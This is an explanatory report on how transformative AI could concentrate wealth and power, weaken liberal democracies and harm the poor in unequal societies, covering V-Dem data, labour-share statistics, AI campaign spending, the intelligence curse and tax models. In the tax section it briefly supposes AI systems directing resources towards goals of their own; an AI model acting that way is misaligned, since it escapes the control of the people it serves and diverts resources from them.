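# How transformative AI could weaken liberal democracies, and what that would mean for people in unequal societies abroad

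## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all economically valuable work and that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet, but economists and political scientists have begun to ask how it would affect liberal democracy, a system that combines free, competitive elections with checks on the executive, the rule of law and equal civil liberties. Fewer people have asked what that would mean for people outside liberal democracies, especially the poor in unequal societies. In this report, an unequal society is a country where a small group holds most of the wealth and power and poor people have little protection from that group.

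One answer is pessimistic, and it goes in five steps:

1. AI takes over much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Wealth and power concentrate among those who own the AI systems and other capital.
3. Liberal democracies weaken, because their governments need ordinary citizens less and a few rich people can bend politics more.
4. Weakened democracies do less to help people abroad and hold back less from harming them.
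5. Poor people in unequal societies suffer for it.

The steps down to the weakening of democracy form the argument's domestic link, and the remaining steps form its foreign link. The suffering in the last step is relative to a world with the same technology and healthier democracies. Poor people need not end up worse off than today, since the same AI might also bring them better medicine or cheaper goods. The whole chain is also less likely to hold than it seems when read through. If each step had an 80% chance of coming true given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance.

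### From automation to weaker democracies

National income divides into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners. If machines replace workers on a large scale, the capital share should grow. That matters to governments in rich countries, which raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that transformative AI may gradually erode both main modern tax bases, labour income and human consumption.

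Some of the new profit would probably be economic rent, which is income above what is needed for an activity to happen, such as monopoly profit or the value of a well-placed piece of land. Rent is attractive to tax because, in principle, the activity continues despite the tax. The political danger is that a rich democracy living off AI profits could come to treat its citizens as rentier states often treat theirs. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource or asset rather than on taxing its people, as Saudi Arabia and Qatar do with oil and gas.

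Work also matters because jobs are the main way people born without capital get a share of what the economy produces, as Tax Geek, a pseudonymous writer on tax and AI, points out. Without jobs, those people may have to rely on the goodwill of owners. This would be a problem even if the owners were not just a handful of billionaires but the richest tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. If they and their descendants held nearly all AI-related capital, everyone else would still have few ways to share in the wealth.

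*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) is the fullest academic statement of the domestic link. Drawing on the historical literature, von Knebel argues that elites shared power largely out of self-interest. Rulers needed mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and, later, educated workers, and they gave people the vote partly in exchange. Transformative AI could undo that bargain by making soldiers and educated workers less necessary. Von Knebel adds that it could help autocrats process information, which has been one of their weak points, and give dictators a military edge that makes coups against them less likely. It could also favour whoever has the fewest scruples about deploying it, and widen economic inequality. He ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the largest threats.

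This reasoning has a gap, because the conditions that gave rise to democracy may not be the ones that sustain it. A country that extended the vote in 1918 because it needed soldiers does not automatically withdraw it once drones replace them. Von Knebel partly acknowledges the gap by treating the rise and survival of democracies as separate questions.

### From weaker democracies to harm abroad

The part of the argument about other countries uses two terms from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Institutions are inclusive if they spread power and wealth widely, and extractive if they concentrate them in a few hands. According to the argument, if the rich democracies, and the United States in particular, handle their own inequality badly and become more extractive, they would cause harm abroad in three ways.

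One effect abroad is the loss of outside pressure for reform. A government that has turned extractive at home has less reason to press other governments to become inclusive, and less standing to do so. It is unclear how well that pressure works now, but the argument depends only on it doing some good.

Another route is immigration. Rich countries admit foreign workers largely because those workers do jobs that locals cannot or will not do. Once machines do those jobs, the case for admitting people weakens, and migrants lose a path out of poverty, as do the families who live on their remittances (the money migrants send home). This route fits poorly into the argument's chain, because a healthy democracy could vote to close its borders for the same reason, and the harm would then occur without any democratic decline. The timing is also uncertain. If AI replaces office workers well before robots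 can lay bricks, rich countries might want more foreign builders for some years.

The last route concerns existing rentier states. Life is very hard for the poorest people in some of them, and foreign attention seems to curb a few of the worst abuses. Qatar changed parts of its labour law amid criticism surrounding the 2022 football World Cup, though it enforces the changes unevenly. If the liberal democracies lose influence or interest, even this restraint could disappear. Official development assistance, the OECD's measure of government aid to poorer countries, is a fourth channel, and a donor government can cut it quickly.

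The argument covers roughly the next 10 to 20 years. Its assumptions are that transformative AI arrives in that time, whether or not it can match people at every cognitive task, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, does not; that humans keep about as much control over AI as they have now; and that no surge of altruism or global coordination leads the winners to share their gains with the rest of the world. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Tax Geek doubts that AI will displace more than about 20% of jobs in rich countries within ten years, because going further would take major advances in robotics, but concedes that this is a slow forecast among people who work on AI.

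The argument is part of a wider forecast in which the other effects on poor countries are fairly mild. Automation should reach them later because more of their people farm or provide services in person, AI models are trained on less information about local conditions, networks are poorer, and replacing low-paid workers saves less money. Their governments rely less on income tax and spend less on safety nets, so the fiscal shock should be milder. Exporters of office services, such as India and the Philippines, would be exposed, as would countries that depend on remittances. Global inequality would probably rise, but one country getting richer does not by itself make another poorer, unless the rich bid up the price of food, energy or minerals that the poor also need. Knowledge that AI produces, such as better storm forecasts or vaccine designs, would tend to spread and benefit everyone.

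The argument's most striking claim is that the weakening of liberal democracies could harm human welfare more than the rise in global inequality itself. This claim is tentative because the effects work in different directions, and nobody has measured them against each other or knows whether the total effect would be good or bad. A firmer, practical conclusion is that poor countries should fare better if rich countries manage their own inequality well.

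### What counts as weakening

Democratic backsliding is a gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually led by an elected government. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg produces the largest dataset on the subject. It uses a broader term, autocratization, for any move away from democracy, including one in a country that is already a dictatorship. Backsliding does not always end in autocracy, but when it does, V-Dem calls that outcome democratic breakdown.

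Backsliding differs from a coup, in which soldiers or other insiders seize power suddenly and illegally, and from state collapse, in which the government can no longer enforce its rules. A backsliding state may be as capable as ever. This matters for people abroad because its leaders still have an aid budget, a visa office and an arms industry, and can choose how to use them. The danger in this argument is that too few people are firmly in charge. Loss of control to AI systems, in which no group of humans directs events, is a separate danger.

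The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts Niger and Burkina Faso, where juntas took power, as autocratizing, along with Hungary, where an elected party weakened democracy over many years.

### How V-Dem measures democracy

Much of what matters in a democracy, such as a parliament's willingness to investigate a president, can't be counted. V-Dem therefore asks experts, more than 4,200 so far, to rate hundreds of specific features of each country, most on a scale from 0 to 4. It then uses a statistical model to combine the ratings and calculate a margin of uncertainty.

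The headline figure is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It has two ingredients. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal component covers the courts, the legislature's hold over the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law. V-Dem combines them as

LDI = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E × L

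where L is the liberal component and E is the electoral index raised to the power 1.585. Half the weight falls on the product, so a country cannot score well on elections alone. For the United States in 2025, an electoral score of 0.74 and a liberal score of 0.75 give about 0.57.

V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive; electoral autocracies hold them, but without enough freedom or fairness; electoral democracies hold free and fair ones; and liberal democracies add the checks and liberties just described. V-Dem counts a country as becoming more or less democratic only when yearly changes of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1.

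By these rules, Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries as autocratizing at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 as democratizing, down from 27. There were 31 liberal democracies, down from a peak of 45 in 2009, and 7% of the world's people lived in them.

The United States accounts for much of the latest drop. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell in a single year from 20th to 51st of 179. Only six one-year falls in any country since 2000 have been larger. Five followed military coups, and the other followed a president's seizure of power in Tunisia. In the United States, the legislature's constraints on the executive declined most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. Elections contributed little to the fall because V-Dem rates most features of elections only in years when a country votes, so the 2025 score still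 includes the good ratings from 2024.

V-Dem therefore moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. The score fell by far more than the margin of error, but the new label is less certain, and Nord and colleagues mark the country as one that could still belong in the higher category. Counting its roughly 340 million people as living in a liberal democracy would raise the share of humanity who do to about 11%.

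### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside V-Dem. In a commentary in the volume by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. They object to population-weighted averages, which let India or the United States drive a global trend, and to arbitrary cut-offs between types of regime. Between 2024 and 2025, the unweighted country average of the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change.

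That figure is consistent with 44 countries autocratizing, because most of them are declining slowly and the change rarely shows in a single year. Over the decade from 2015, 48 countries fell by a significant amount and 15 rose.

The foreign link depends on how much economic weight liberal democracies have, so the report's GDP-weighted average is more relevant here than a plain count of countries. That average has fallen by more than 36% from its peak in 2000. But it falls whenever an autocracy such as China grows faster than the democracies, even if no democracy has weakened.

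The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic objection in work published in 2024. They looked at countable indicators, such as how often governments lose elections and by what margin, and found little sign of a global decline over the preceding decade. They suggested that the experts might have grown more pessimistic and begun to rate the same conduct more harshly. Researchers who work with V-Dem replied that countable indicators miss the methods modern incumbents prefer, such as pressuring broadcasters or ignoring parliament, and that they had found little evidence that the experts had grown more pessimistic.

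The two sides disagree less than they seem to. V-Dem's own ratings show no average decline over the past decade in the integrity of elections in countries that still hold them. The decline in expert ratings is mostly in freedom of expression and association, which are the hardest to measure by counting events, and in the return of coups, which are easy to count. So the dispute is mainly about how far freedom of expression and association have eroded. In the United States, a change of mood among experts could have exaggerated the drop but cannot explain all of it, because the president dismissed inspectors general at no fewer than 17 agencies and signed 225 executive orders in a year when Congress passed 49 laws.

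AI did not cause this decline. The wave of autocratization that V-Dem tracks began about 25 years ago, long before today's AI systems existed, and Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline to executive overreach and to a Congress that gave up its powers. The events of 2025 and 2026 are therefore not evidence for the domestic link, but they are relevant to the foreign link because they show how a rich democracy treats the rest of the world once its own institutions have weakened, whatever the cause.

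## How concentrated ownership of AI could become political power

Within a democracy, AI could shift income from workers to whoever owns the models, chips, power supply and data centres. Those owners can spend some of the money on politics, or become so useful to the government that it hesitates to oppose them. American statistics already show a fall in the share of income going to wages, but it is much harder to establish how much of that fall is due to AI and how reliably wealth turns into political power.

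### From wages to profits

Two hourly figures determine the labour share:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ value of output per hour

so the share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, even if nobody loses a job. The United States is in that position. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. In the early 1950s they received about 65%, as a chart from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, shows.

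A broader measure compares pay and benefits with all income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's latest figure and reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The two percentages differ mainly because the broader one also counts income from housing and government and leaves out the bureau's estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work.

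Most of this decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it is probably not the first sign of automation. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, attributes the earlier fall to offshoring and weaker trade unions. Productivity growth is not yet unusual either, averaging 2.3% a year since late 2019 compared with 2.2% since 1947. Small movements mean little because the figures are revised. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. A few months later, the first figure for early 2026 was 54.1%, also a record low, so the bureau must have revised the earlier figure upwards in between.

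A slow decline could still turn into a collapse. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* explains how this happens in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) In their model, wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough that people always have harder tasks to move on to. But wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and machines reach it. They can also collapse earlier if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates new uses for them.

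### Who gets the profits

A falling labour share would matter little if everyone owned an equal amount of capital. In recent years, the richest tenth of American households have held close to nine-tenths of company shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth. These figures exclude pension rights, which the accounts list separately, so they somewhat overstate the concentration, though pensions also favour people who had good jobs.

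Economists at the International Monetary Fund found a similar pattern when they modelled AI's effect on household wealth in Britain. According to Dorrell, the workers with the highest incomes depended least on wages, held the most wealth and stood to gain most from rising share prices. AI was also more likely to make them more productive than to replace them, so the workers who would profit most were also the best protected against losing wages.

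The AI industry is made up of a few enormously valuable companies. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, put the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026. It also listed the chipmaker Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that AI investment added an estimated $550 billion to the fortunes of American technology billionaires in 2025. Amodei told an interviewer that this concentration of power had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

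Concentrated markets and concentrated ownership are different problems, and breaking up companies helps with the first but does little about the second. A monopoly whose shares were held in every citizen's pension would charge high prices but pay much of the money back. If a few thousand families owned an entire industry, strong competition would keep prices low, but everyone else would still have no capital.

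### Campaign money and lobbying

The 2026 midterm elections were the first in which AI money played a large part. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the vote. Many of these groups were super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million, less than half that total, across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

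The donors disagreed about how tightly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also made large donations. The rival network, Public First, draws much of its support from Anthropic and favours tighter regulation. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future attacked Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. He lost to a rival who had also campaigned on AI safety.

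By mid-2026, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by the AI industry committee Leading the Future had won their primaries, CNBC reported. Such win rates are a poor guide to influence, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main network boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the writer Molly White sorted those races by how close they were and found that the network had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

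The general election went badly for both the crypto and AI industries. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Most of the money spent on those losing races came from crypto, and the largest part of it was $64 million for Ohio's Senate seat. AI groups spent only about $7 million on the nine races because they had mostly avoided close contests. Their largest loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent between $4 million and $5 million on a Republican whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

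This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which the richest industry picks the legislature, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which the industry is far richer. AI companies could have spent much more, since the $79 million was less than a ten-thousandth of the value of either OpenAI or Anthropic. Their influence was limited because voters had noticed AI and disliked it, and because rival AI companies were paying for opposite messages. More money would not remove voters' dislike and might make it worse. But the companies would stop opposing each other if they agreed on what they wanted, for instance on keeping their taxes low.

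Lobbying requires less public support than winning an election. Voters have opinions about a data centre near their homes, but few follow procurement contracts or liability clauses. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies already gained influence over federal policy after giving millions to President Trump's inauguration, although a friendly president might have chosen the same policies without the donations. Influence over Congress is also hard to establish. Several political scientists have found that policy follows the wishes of rich Americans more closely than those of the middle class, but the two groups agree on most questions, so it is hard to tell which group a given law was meant to please.

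Wealthy people may also find it easier to block a policy than to get their preferred candidates elected. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, lists billionaires who lost their own races in November or backed candidates who lost. But California's proposed wealth tax was trailing the day after the vote.

### Platforms, and governments that need a supplier

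Owners can also influence what people read and watch. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns both an AI developer, xAI, and the social network X. Some evidence from older media suggests that a change of owner affects coverage. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain found in 2019 that when the Sinclair group bought local American television stations, their news shifted to the right and covered more national politics in place of local stories. A platform's owner can use subtler methods, such as a small change in ranking that affects millions of people and that outsiders can barely detect. But owning platforms and AI models did not make the industry popular, as the 2026 results showed.

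A third route is dependence, which requires no persuasion. Once a government runs its tax office, hospitals and armed forces on a few companies' systems, those companies can bargain with it as a sole supplier would. Musk used a small version of this power in 2022, when he turned down a request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Carvalho imagines AI companies using the same power across a whole economy, in effect calling a strike in a foreign country by withdrawing the systems that do its work. They could also quietly give a disfavoured customer a worse model, which the customer would struggle to prove.

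AI companies also depend on governments, which are large customers, grant permits for power stations and can seize assets in an emergency. Governments' dependence on AI companies is most dangerous for countries that buy AI from abroad, because they lack this leverage over the supplier.

### Do unequal democracies erode more often?

If wealth damages democracy by any of these routes, unequal democracies should erode more often than equal ones. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes tested this in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2025), which statistically compares democracies around the world in recent decades. They found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of whether elected leaders would go on to undermine their country's institutions. Even rich and long-established democracies were vulnerable when they were very unequal.

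The finding is directly relevant to the United States, but inequality could be a good predictor without being a cause. Unequal countries often also have weak courts, corrupt parties or deep ethnic divisions, and statistical controls only roughly account for these. Causation can also run the other way, as when a government gains control of the courts and unions and then enriches its allies. Because inequality changes slowly, it is more useful for distinguishing risky countries from safe ones than for explaining why a democracy weakened in a particular year.

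The result is also hard to apply to AI. Stokes favours an explanation that works through voters, in which inequality breeds resentment and distrust, and an ambitious leader turns these against the courts and the press. Owners buying influence is a different mechanism and needs a different remedy, because generous benefits might calm the resentment but leave the owners' power untouched. The data come from economies in which nearly every adult could sell their labour, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold where most could not.

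### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho combines these routes in a scenario he presents as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention. He bases it on four features of AI. It automates thinking, so displaced workers may have no higher-skilled work to move into. The same systems serve almost every industry. A few companies can deliver them worldwide over the internet. Governments also regard them as vital to national security. He adds that the economic half of the scenario depends on the best models remaining expensive to build and hard to copy.

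In this scenario, a government anxious about China and desperate for growth exempts AI companies from ordinary rules, helps finance them and guards their secrets. Cheap capital and lighter regulation then let them buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and business software firms. They also gain power over firms they do not own. For example, an insurer might dismiss its claims staff because AI does the job for $10 million a year less. The AI provider can then raise its price by nearly $10 million, and the insurer will probably pay because rebuilding the department would cost more. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho thinks the combined effect could be an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the world economy and merges with the security services.

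At first, AI companies influence politics by familiar means, such as donations, lobbying and bargaining over how to replace lost income tax. Later, the rich stop needing other people's work, so they lose their material interest in public schools, health care and democratic government. A wealthy family might even leave the market and use its own robots to grow its food and build its houses. Meanwhile, other people learn less because studying no longer pays, which makes them even easier to replace. In the most extreme version of this scenario, the elite lets the rest of humanity die or kills them.

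Carvalho does not estimate the probability of any part of this scenario, and its two halves do not fully fit together. Families whose own robots supply all their needs would have little use for the giant companies of the first half. It is also unclear who would end up in charge. If the companies merge with the security services, armed officials may come to control the shareholders, as happens in many autocracies. Still, the later stage does not depend on the earlier one, because owners could stop needing workers even in a competitive AI industry.

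### What could break the chain

Competition might pass most of the gains to users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. If rivals can always catch up so cheaply, AI companies will earn thin margins and nobody will be able to threaten a country by withdrawing its AI. Carvalho accepts that this weakens the black-hole scenario but expects the profits to move elsewhere. In the internet boom of the 1990s, investors expected network equipment suppliers such as Cisco to profit most, but Google, Amazon and Facebook did instead. Profits can also move to scarce inputs such as chips, land and electricity, which all AI developers need however hard they compete. Cheap AI would help people who still have an income, but it would do much less for those who relied entirely on selling their work and can no longer find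 buyers for it.

Demand for human work might also last. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Dorrell cites, argues that people may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, and may feel that medicine and politics morally require a person. New kinds of jobs may appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Workers have also used their remaining leverage. American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood writers won limits on AI in scripts after striking for nearly five months. This is probably the best reply for the next ten years. Over a longer period, it depends on tastes that could change and on whether jobs that exist because people prefer humans can employ most adults.

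Governments can also restrain companies directly. The United States passed its first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890, when Standard Oil and other giant companies seemed too rich to oppose. The November results suggest that American voters would support something similar for AI. But in Carvalho's scenario, national security gives the government a reason to protect firms instead of restraining them. The best time to act is therefore early, while workers can still strike and no company is too important to lose.

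### Sharing the capital

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains would pay people an income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort these proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that earns that income. They consider only what a government should do with the revenue from taxing AI profits, not how to tax them. The last column of the table below shows what citizens' control would mean in a crisis.

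| Scheme | Who controls the capital | What citizens could do if the payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Appeal to the owners' goodwill |
| Universal basic income: cash for everyone | Private owners, within the law | Vote for a different government |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and can pay out the dividends | The government | Vote for a different government |
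| Universal basic capital: everyone receives shares of their own | Citizens, as shareholders | Vote in elections and at shareholder meetings |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Citizens, directly | Shut down their own machines |

A basic income would give citizens money but almost no power. They would keep the vote, but if votes no longer influenced government, they would have nothing else to bargain with. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports large groups whose work has little market value, above all the elderly, and those transfers have been stable. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since pensioners vote in large numbers, have working children and once paid in themselves. A population that had never worked could still vote in large numbers, but it would have no working children and would never have paid in.

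A sovereign wealth fund gives the public a stake that it keeps when a company moves abroad, and lets the state act as a shareholder as well as a regulator. But it also puts the capital in the government's hands, which helps if the danger comes from billionaires and makes matters worse if it comes from a president who wants income that parliament doesn't have to approve. A fund can support a healthy democracy but cannot replace one. Norway and Saudi Arabia both have large funds, and the difference between them is who controls the government.

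Universal basic capital spreads both income and formal power, but each person gets very little power. One small shareholder among 200 million cannot change the outcome of a company vote, and if people hold their shares through index funds, the fund managers usually cast the votes. People may also sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers, but many sold them for very little, and insiders gained control of industry. A ban on selling would prevent this but would also limit people's freedom.

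The kill switch is the only scheme that reproduces what a strike does now. Each citizen would own particular machines and could stop them. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that it would be immensely risky if done badly, since anyone able to hack or bribe enough owners could shut down a hospital or a power grid. They include it to show how far the other schemes fall short of direct control.

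They also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy shares with their basic income. One reason is that many would save too little, having grown up in a world where wages were enough. Another is that a large fund can invest more cheaply and in companies closed to small savers. The most important reason here is that each person who holds some capital makes it a little harder for a few owners to dominate the rest. Because everyone shares that protection, individuals left to themselves would buy less capital than society needs. None of these schemes would reach people in poor countries unless its designers chose to include them.

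Competition policy divides power without giving any of it directly to citizens. Carvalho wants regulators to return to the original purpose of antitrust law and look at who controls the economy as a whole, as well as at each company's share of its market. For example, someone could buy 51% of a company worth $100 billion, which then buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. That person would control firms worth a combined $300 billion but have a claim to only about 30% of their profits. A regulator who examined each market separately could miss this control.

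His other main domestic proposal is to fill some seats in the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens filled its councils and juries. Donors could not choose these members, but lobbyists could still court them afterwards, and beginners may be easier to mislead. The proposal would bring citizens no income, but of all these remedies it would give them the most direct control over the state, as long as the state still obeys its legislature.

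## What happens when governments stop depending on taxed wages

If AI reduced revenue from taxes on wages and spending, governments could run short of money. Or they could raise plenty from other sources, and then have less reason to care whether their citizens are educated, employed or content. The second outcome is the greater danger to democracy, and much of the evidence about it comes from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue.

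### Why taxpayers got a say

According to the fiscal theory of representation, rulers share power with the people whose money they need. The standard example is early modern Europe. Wars had become so expensive that rulers could no longer pay for them from traditional income, such as rents from their own land and the sale of offices, so they tried to tax more of their subjects and to tax them regularly. Subjects could hide their wealth, move it or refuse to pay, and forcing them was slow and costly. It was often cheaper to bargain, with the ruler accepting an assembly that had a say over taxes and spending, and the taxpayers paying more willingly.

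The theory explains parliaments better than it explains democracy. The English Parliament that secured control over taxation in the late seventeenth century represented a small property-owning minority, and most adults could not vote until 1918. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis also objects that such accounts make taxation sound like a contract and play down its coercion.

Employees today can rarely bargain with the government by withholding tax, because their employers deduct it. But a government that relies on taxing wages collects more when people earn more, so it has a financial reason to pay for schools, roads and hospitals, and to fear strikes, emigration and a large black market.

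### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be worse governed than their income would suggest. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because those people either bring in money or can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. Once AI does the work, people would stop bringing in money, and the state would instead collect taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems.

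Drago and Laine argue that parents' desire for human teachers would not be enough to keep those teachers employed, because a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them. They expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil because oil runs out, giving its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to run it. A country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income might also fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI.

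Oil states vary widely in how well their people fare. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who would have less to fear from a revolt.

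The comparison with oil is weakest on who receives the money. Political scientists often reserve the term "rentier state" for a country whose rents come from abroad and go straight to the treasury. AI profits would go first to companies, which the government would then have to tax. If the fiscal theory is right, the government would still have to bargain, but with the owners of AI instead of workers. The result might resemble eighteenth-century Britain more than Saudi Arabia, with a parliament of the rich that restrains the government and does little for everyone else. If the state owned the AI companies, Saudi Arabia would be the closer parallel, which is one risk of the public ownership funds described earlier.

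### Revenue and dependence are different problems

Suppose a country has an income of 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners receive 40 and pay 15%. AI then cuts the workers' share to 20. The table shows the government's revenue before and after that change, and in two scenarios that could follow.

| Situation | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total revenue | Labour's part of revenue |
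|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour earns 60 of 100 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| Labour earns 20 of 100 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 33% |
| Labour earns 40 of 200, because income has doubled | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33% |
| Labour earns 20 of 100, and the capital tax rises to 22.5% | 6 | 18 | 24 | 25% |

The shift to capital costs the government a quarter of its revenue. If AI also doubles the country's income, the government ends up with 50% more revenue than it had at the start, but workers still supply only a third of it. Raising the tax on capital also replaces the lost revenue, but makes the government depend even less on workers. A finance minister could therefore consider the revenue problem solved even though workers had lost most of their financial leverage.

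Real governments have more sources of income than this. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collect an average of about a third of GDP in tax. Roughly a quarter of that revenue comes from social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, and almost another quarter from personal income tax. Taxes on goods and services provide a little under a third, and taxes on company profits about an eighth. Because some personal income tax falls on investments, wages directly supply somewhat less than half of the total. But people also pay much of the tax on goods out of their wages.

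Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when rich countries' revenues look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75%. Company taxes still provide a far smaller share of revenue in OECD countries than oil does in either country.

### Which taxes could replace those on wages

Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes would still raise money as AI replaces labour. They begin with the most that a government could collect from wages if it cared only about revenue. Let α be the capital share, so that workers receive 1 − α of output, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when tax takes more of their pay. Then

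maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the government can collect at most 46% of output when capital receives 40%, and it does so by taxing wages at 77%. When capital receives 80%, the maximum falls to 18%, even though the revenue-maximizing tax rate rises to 91%. When capital receives 95%, the maximum is 5%. As α approaches 1, the government would take nearly all of every wage and still collect almost none of the economy's output, though revenue could rise in absolute terms if AI made the economy grow fast enough.

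A lasting consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth, and it continues to collect money from owners after wages have disappeared. If the government permanently adds 25% to every price, a worker who earns 100 can buy only what 80 bought before, as if the state had taken 20% of the wage. The same is true of an owner with 100 in the bank, although the state hasn't taxed the savings directly.

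A consumption tax also does not affect the choice between spending and saving, because the rate is the same now and later. An annual tax on investment returns makes saving less attractive, so people invest less and the economy grows more slowly. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary returns only if something limited the consumption tax, such as evasion or people producing more for themselves at home. They make an exception for economic rent, which they would tax at every stage. They estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its current taxes.

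This arrangement fails if the winners do not consume. A few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all their profits in more AI, or AI systems might direct resources towards goals of their own. The government would then have to tax capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on the tax it pays. If the tax is too low, people are needlessly poor today. If it is too high, the capital that will pay for everything later grows too slowly. In their simplest version, the best rate is

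tax rate = 1 − β

where β is the value people place on well-being next year compared with this year. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives 4%.

That 4% tax applies to the whole stock of capital plus the year's return. If 100 of capital becomes 120 in a year, the tax takes 4.8, or about a quarter of the gain. The best rate also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. The simplest version of the model uses a logarithmic formula for this, so the best rate doesn't depend on how fast AI capital grows. Under an assumption that Korinek and Lockwood consider closer to the evidence, and with the same 20% return, the best rate is about 11%, which would take nearly two-thirds of the gain.

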